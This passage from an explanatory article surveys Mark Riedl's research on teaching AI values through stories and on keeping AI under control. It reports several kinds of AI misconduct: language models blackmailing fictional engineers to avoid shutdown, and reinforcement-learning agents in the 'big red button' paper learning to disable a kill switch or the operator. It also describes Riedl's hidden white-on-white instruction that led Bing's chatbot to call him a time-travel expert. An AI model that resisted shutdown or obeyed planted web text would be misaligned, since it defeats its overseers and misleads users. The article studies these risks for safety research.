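The method also worked when ChatGPT wrote the stories without detailed knowledge of the game. One of its shopping stories mentions a mall directory that does not exist in the game, but the agent learned from the remaining details. This result is useful because stories by people who have never seen a robot's surroundings will contain many such mismatches.

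Like Quixote, Story Shaping gives an agent whatever values its story has. In a fantasy game, the researchers used different stories to create an adventurer, a thief, a bum and a thug. The thug's story ends with him killing a watchmaker who had cheated him. Between 58 and 73 percent of raters correctly picked the agent trained on the matching story, and the thug was the easiest to recognize.

### Explaining a move in Frogger

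Riedl's interest in machines that people can understand, part of what he calls human-centered AI, led to a different use of human judges. In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, including Riedl and Harrison, built a program that gives everyday reasons for moves in *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river of floating logs.

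Sixty people played a version of the game that paused after each move while they said aloud why they had made it. This produced more than 2,000 pairs of moves and explanations. A neural network then learned to produce an explanation from a game position and a move, much as a translation program turns one language into another. One version of the network received only the squares around the frog and produced short reasons, such as that the path ahead was clear. The other received the whole board and produced longer reasons that mentioned plans.

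In the first study, 128 people watched five moves and rated three explanations of each: one from the network, one picked at random from the collection, and one human explanation that the researchers had chosen as the best. They rated their confidence in the character's ability and whether the explanation sounded human, justified the move, and helped them understand the move. The network's explanations scored higher than the random ones on all four measures but lower than the human ones. The random explanations were easy to beat, since many would have mentioned things that weren't happening.

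In a second study, 65 people compared the two versions of the network. Of these, 48 had more confidence in the agent when it gave long explanations, and 15 when it gave short ones. By similar margins, participants said they would also prefer long explanations from a companion robot that had made a mistake or done something unexpected.

Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing explanation need not describe the computation that produced the move. Their program gives the reason a person might have had. The moves that participants rated came from human players, so there was no machine decision for the explanations to get right or wrong. The researchers had also found that an agent could learn to play well when given only part of the board. The explanations people preferred came from a network given the whole board, so they could cite a distant log that such an agent had never taken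 into account. That may be harmless in a game, but after an accident, an explanation of this kind could give an investigator false confidence about what went wrong.

### Language models trained on stories

In 2016, the main obstacle to Riedl's proposal was that no program could read well enough to learn from ordinary stories. Language models are now trained on large numbers of them, and researchers can change the training text and test whether a model's behavior changes.

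*Story Imprinting* (2026) provides the most direct support for his hypothesis. In one experiment, researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of the stories, the person asking for help becomes insulting and the helper responds with friendly but subtly harmful advice. After this training, the model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of ordinary conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. When trained on the harmless stories alone, it gave harmful advice in 0.9 percent of conversations with rude users.

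In another experiment, closer to what Riedl meant by tacit values, the model Kimi-K2.6 picked up a preference that no character stated. It was trained on stories in which a helper gives good advice about spreadsheets and never complains, but the narration describes body language that suggests dislike. After this training, the model chose a spreadsheet task 16 percent of the time when the alternative was a task that involved comforting somebody. The figure was 43 percent after neutral stories and 66 percent after stories in which the helper seemed to enjoy spreadsheets.

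The same research complicates Riedl's expectation that average behavior would emerge from enough stories. The researchers trained a model on equal numbers of stories about helpful and dismissive characters, and gave each group a different verbal quirk. The model later used the helpful characters' quirk in about 50 percent of trials and the dismissive characters' in about 10 percent. So how often a behavior appears only partly determines what a model learns, because it picks up more from characters who resemble the role it plays.

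This might protect a polite assistant from picking up the quirks of antiheroes, but only weakly, since the model showed the other quirk when the researchers instructed it to be dismissive. The resemblance also doesn't have to be moral. Characters who owned mugs or sweatshirts from elite universities passed on their quirks more than twice as often as otherwise identical characters whose items came from less prestigious ones. All these stories were short, artificial and nearly plotless, so they don't show what a model would learn from a novel.

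Stories can affect a model's judgment even without further training. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) reports that prolonged exposure to emotionally negative stories made several models less accurate on standard tests of moral decision-making.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied text about AI, including science fiction, news articles and research papers. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and asked them to choose between a safe and an unsafe action in thousands of written scenarios. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the unsafe action 45 percent of the time. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, about 1 percent of the total, reduced this to 9 percent. Adding documents about misbehaving systems instead raised the rate from 45 to 51 percent, but had no effect on scenarios from sources they did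 not cover. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text helped less than adding good examples, lowering the rate to 31 percent.

The benefit lasted through the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples gave bad answers 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. But these are answers to multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the safe answer may not act on it when it has a task to finish.

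Anthropic has used stories in training its Claude models. In earlier tests, models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that training on documents about Claude's intended values, together with fictional stories about a well-behaved AI, could cut such misconduct to less than a third. This figure does not isolate the effect of the stories, because the two were used together. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that every Claude model since October 2025 had scored zero on the blackmail evaluation. Good scores can be misleading, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, nearly stopped blackmailing after training on artificial scenarios, but it still misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

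A model can also know a norm and still break it. Suppose a company tests a model's hacking skills and tells it that every computer it can reach is simulated, when one actually belongs to a stranger. The model might be able to explain why breaking into a stranger's computer is wrong, yet dismiss the signs that this one is real and break in. That would illustrate the gap between modeling a norm and acting on it, but it would not test Riedl's hypothesis, because nobody would have varied what the model had read.

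## Riedl's public views on AI risk and human-centered AI

When Riedl introduced Quixote in early 2016, well-known people were warning that AI could be a disaster for humanity. Elon Musk had compared AI research to "summoning the demon", and the physicist Stephen Hawking had said that creating AI might be our worst mistake ever. Riedl told WABE, Atlanta's public radio station, that his research would help ease some of these concerns (*Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values*). He had begun the work the year before, after a public discussion about banning future robotics research.

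### Harm without malice

Riedl was more direct with Vice. "I don't believe in Skynet scenarios or Singularity scenarios," he said, meaning scenarios where AIs rise up and decide that people are bad for them. Skynet is the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, and the singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves beyond human control. He also said he didn't think AI would really come to threaten us.

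As Vice paraphrased his reasons, Riedl thought it unlikely, at least for now, that anyone would build the kind of general, sentient intelligence Musk and Hawking had in mind. He also said that AI would harm people because it doesn't understand what harm is, not out of malice. The pharmacy robot, for example, steals without knowing that theft exists. If ignorance is the problem, teaching the machine about people is the natural solution.

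Researchers who worry about an AI takeover mostly agree with Riedl about malice. They argue that a capable system could do grave harm without it, because gaining resources and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, and people may get in the way of both. They also argue that such a system need not be ignorant of what harm is. A con artist, for example, understands what will hurt a victim, which makes the fraud easier. Teaching a machine what harm is therefore helps only if something also makes the machine avoid it.

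This reply undermines what Riedl told Vice more than it undermines Quixote, the system he built. Quixote uses rewards to try to give an agent a motive as well as knowledge, though the motive is only a preference.

The Vice interview, now ten years old, is still the strongest evidence of Riedl's view on AI takeover. Georgia Tech's list of his press appearances includes another article on the subject, about whether *The Terminator* could really happen. His 2016 answer was partly a judgment about the technology of the day, so it doesn't establish whether he feels the same way about the systems of 2026.

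### The big red button

In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) described one way people could lose control of a robot. They expected that robots working near people would always need a kill switch, or "big red button", because a robot can have faulty sensors or an incomplete goal, or may try risky actions while it learns. But a reinforcement learning agent collects less reward when somebody stops it. If a robot trying random actions happens to block the way to the button, it runs longer and collects more reward, so it becomes more likely to block the button again.

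The robot only has to discover that its attempts go better after it locks a certain door, and it can do this without knowing that the button exists. Riedl and Harrison include disabling the human operator among the actions that could have the same effect. Within about a year of dismissing Skynet, Riedl was describing how a machine might learn to attack the person in charge of it. The two positions are compatible because the robot in the paper acts without malice, but the second position makes that much less reassuring.

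Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong introduced the problem in 2016 and proved that a change to the learning rule could solve it. Their method works only if researchers relax one setting slowly enough, and they have to find the right speed by experiment. Riedl and Harrison also considered giving the agent extra reward to make up for what it loses during an interruption, but the right amount is hard to set. Too little leaves the agent with a reason to disable the button, and too much could make interruptions attractive.

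They proposed moving the agent into a simulation instead. When the operator presses the button, the physical robot stops and the operator takes over its controls. The robot's software then receives sensor data from a virtual copy of its surroundings and sends its commands to a virtual body. The agent continues its task there and keeps earning reward, so it has no loss of reward to learn from. The name comes from the film *The Matrix*, in which humans unknowingly live in a simulation.

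Bringing the agent back is harder, because the operator may have moved the robot away from its work, and the agent would lose reward during the return trip. Riedl and Harrison therefore run two copies for a while. One drives the real robot back without learning, while the other keeps learning and collecting reward in the simulation. When the real robot reaches a state that gives the highest reward it has ever received, the system shuts down the virtual copy and transfers what that copy learned to the robot.

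They tested this on a small grid. The agent earned 10 points for each step it spent on a goal square and lost one point for each step anywhere else. A simulated person walked around the grid and sometimes pressed the button, which sent the agent away from the goal in a random direction. The agent could disable the button by going to its square. Training lasted 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each.

| Condition | Points in a trial | Agent disables the button |
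|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training, ordinary button | 9,945 | Yes |
| Interruptions during training, simulation and two-copy return | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions during training, simulation and immediate return | 9,758 | No |

The agent had a strong incentive to disable the button. When it did so, it scored only 22 points less than in a trial without interruptions, because disabling the button took two extra steps. The agent in the second row, which left the button alone, lost more than 4,300 points. With the simulation and the two-copy return, the agent recorded the highest possible score, but some of those points were for simulated work, since the real robot spent 263 steps under remote control or on its way back.

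The version with the immediate return also left the button intact in this test. But when Riedl and Harrison moved the button one square and removed the one-point penalty, that version learned to disable the button every time. The version with two copies did not, though they had no formal proof that it never would.

The technique's main weakness is that it works only if the agent cannot tell the simulation from the real world. This is easy on a grid, where the copy can be exact. Riedl and Harrison expected computer graphics to become good enough to fool a robot's cameras, but the virtual world also has to behave like the real one. If the task is harder in the virtual world, the agent may still learn to associate the button with lower reward and avoid it. If the task is easier, the agent may press the button itself. They also warn that the technique guarantees nothing once an agent can inspect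 and change its own code.

The method conflicts with the rest of Riedl's research, in which he tries to give machines a better understanding of the world, because a robot that understood people well might notice that the customers in its virtual pharmacy were more predictable than real people.

The grid agents also had to lose reward before they learned to protect themselves. The agent in the second row never touched the button because nobody had interrupted it during training. A system that can plan doesn't need that experience. The language models that blackmailed fictional engineers learned from messages in the test that a shutdown was coming. Even when the simulation works, the agent learns nothing from the interruption. If the operator stopped the robot because it was about to run into someone, its virtual copy could finish the same movement and collect its usual reward.

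### Two demands on AI

Riedl set out a broader program in his 2019 essay on human-centered AI, arguing that AI systems should understand people, including their culture, and should help people understand the systems. Both goals rest on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. People use it constantly with each other, but it fails with machines, which may solve a problem in a very strange way even when they are working as designed. Machines, for their part, can't tell why people do what they do because they did not grow up in a society.

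The research on stories falls under the first demand. Riedl divides common sense into facts, such as which side of the road cars drive on, and procedures, such as a waiter not bringing the bill until someone asks. Existing databases held many of the facts but few of the procedures. He also suggests that a system able to reason about social norms could avoid discrimination in situations its developers had not foreseen. That would work only where the norms are fair.

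The second demand is for explanation. When a machine surprises people, they ask, "Why did you do that?" Much research on explanation helps experts find faults in a model, but Riedl argues that ordinary users want a remedy, meaning a way to correct a failure or get compensation for it. They first need to know roughly what went wrong, such as a bad sensor, a mistaken model or biased data.

The explanations his group generated for *Frogger* don't meet this need very well, since a customer won't learn from a plausible human reason that the robot's camera failed. Riedl accepts that such explanations are only part of the solution and cannot answer follow-up questions. He also asks when it is appropriate to use one black box, a system whose workings users cannot see, to explain another.

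His interest in remedies is also in tension with his view that the person who gave the robot incomplete instructions is at fault. Someone who asked for medicine in the ordinary way and received stolen goods would expect the manufacturer to provide a remedy. When an audience member at the 2017 National Academies workshop asked whether the robot or the human should be held responsible for the theft, Riedl replied that such questions are why the legal system needs to play a role in AI.

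Riedl and Upol Ehsan, who led the *Frogger* research, later extended the second demand to workplaces that use AI. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) describes social transparency, which means attaching to an AI system's output a record of who did what with it, when and why. In one scenario, a sales bid fails even though the AI model is accurate and its technical explanation is available. The record could show, for example, that a colleague had earlier offered the same customer a lower price because the customer was short of money, which no explanation of the model's calculations would reveal.

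Social transparency requires no change to the model and works even if nobody can see inside it, which makes it practical for companies that rent their AI from someone else. But it depends on employees writing honest notes, and a worker who ignored the software and lost a sale has a reason not to. It also shows only how people have used a system, so it would do little to explain why a robot ran into somebody.

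The website of Riedl's lab lists value alignment under responsible AI, alongside explanation and the reduction of harm from algorithms.

### GPT-3 and a time travel expert

In September 2020 Microsoft announced an exclusive license to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that was unusually large at the time. Riedl responded with *AI Democratization in the Era of GPT-3*, an essay in The Gradient about who would be able to build things with AI. He defined democratization as enabling everyone to create AI systems. For that, people need access to models, algorithms and computing power, ideally in a form they can use without advanced mathematics.

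Researchers could download earlier language models and often run them on a single machine. GPT-3 was too big to run on one, and training a copy would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Outsiders could only send text to OpenAI's computers and receive text back, so OpenAI could decide who had access and withdraw it at any time. Riedl wondered what would happen to a charity that couldn't pay, or to activists campaigning for regulation of the technology industry. He also asked whether OpenAI might study its customers' requests and copy their best ideas, and how people harmed by the model's output would know where it came from.

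Riedl feared that OpenAI would become an arbiter of ethics, deciding which uses were acceptable while also trying to make a profit, and he asked whether the public trusted it to do so. This is close to Moreno's question about who chooses the stories. In 2016 Riedl had hoped to avoid that question by giving the machine everything a culture had written. By 2020 he could see that whoever owned the machine would have power over its use, regardless of which texts it had been given.

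Several companies have since released models much stronger than GPT-3 for anyone to download, so OpenAI did not become the only gatekeeper. Riedl's worry about cost has held up better, since the largest of these models still need far more hardware than most people own.

In the same essay, Riedl described a "windfall" theory of the singularity, in which the first company to develop true artificial general intelligence would dominate almost every industry and become a global monopoly. He wrote that he did not subscribe to the theory, without giving his reasons, but warned that companies that did believe it would have to stop sharing their research. The theory does not address whether the company could control what it had built.

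In 2023 Riedl showed how easily an outsider could influence a chatbot. He added a line to his website, in white text on a white background, asking Microsoft's Bing chatbot to mention that he was a time travel expert. Visitors couldn't see the line, but Bing could read it and soon described him that way. Judith Donath and the security writer Bruce Schneier recount the episode in *The Rise of Large-Language-Model Optimization* (2024), and add that Bing later stopped giving this answer. They expect companies and politicians to use similar tricks to get favorable treatment from chatbots.

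Schneier and Donath call this indirect prompt injection and describe it as manipulating a model's training data. But Bing's chatbot looked up web pages while answering, so it more likely found the line during that search than in its training data. Either way, the model followed the sentence as an instruction when it was supposed to treat it only as information. One success doesn't show how often such tricks work, and Riedl chose an easy target, since few other pages would have discussed whether he was an expert on time travel.

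The episode is also a problem for his hope that unusual texts would be averaged out, because a machine that uses a few pages about one person has very little text to average.

### The 2017 forecasts

At the National Academies workshop in August 2017, Riedl predicted that within three to five years AI agents would use common sense and knowledge of the world to meet people's needs, hold longer conversations and adapt their behavior to different cultures. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a few months after that period ended, and long conversations with a machine soon became ordinary. He was nearly right about conversation, which was good timing given that no such system existed when he spoke. His prediction about culture is harder to judge, because a chatbot will adopt another country's manners if a user asks, but Riedl wanted machines that would know what was appropriate without being told.

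He also said that learning values from stories on the internet would require deep learning, which uses large neural networks, though researchers did not yet know how to do it. His own systems at the time still relied on small sets of stories about a single topic.

Riedl hoped to see more autonomous systems in social settings by 2027, along with ways to address broader concerns about AI safety. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities. He also thought that people and AI would still be far from understanding each other in 2027, which seems right, since even a model's developers often cannot tell why it gave a particular answer. He expected that military teammates, machines that work alongside soldiers, could become more common between 2027 and 2037, so it is too early to judge that prediction.

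The forecasts are broad enough that a generous reader could count most of them as correct. They leave out AI's effect on employment, which is a prominent topic in Riedl's most recent interview.

### Star Trek and the choice to keep people

In November 2026 Riedl joined actors from several *Star Trek* series on a panel about AI at a convention in Philadelphia. He discussed the panel in *Fascinating* (2026), a Georgia Tech interview published on December 1. Asked which episode best represented AI, he had chosen *The Ultimate Computer*, from the original 1960s series, in which a new machine takes over running the starship and the crew wonder what they will do if nobody needs them. He said it anticipated what software engineers and mathematicians now face, the prospect of a drastically smaller job market.

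He drew a more hopeful lesson from *The Next Generation*, a later series. The ship's computer could do most of the crew's jobs, but the people in that society have chosen to keep human expertise and decision-making. Riedl concluded that our society can make the same choice.

The choice may be harder to make than the series suggests. In the same interview, Riedl said film producers are under extraordinary pressure to adopt AI. A producer who keeps human actors while competitors replace theirs may go out of business, so the choice would probably have to come from laws, union contracts or audiences.

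Riedl had some hope that audiences would still value human work. He said that AI-made work is becoming harder to distinguish from human work in the visual arts, but that AI is "well behind" in storytelling. He offered no measurements, though he has worked on machines that tell stories for more than two decades. He accepted that AI might catch up, but asked how much people would value its work if it did. He said that an artist gives up part of a finite life to make something, while a computer can produce its version in moments.
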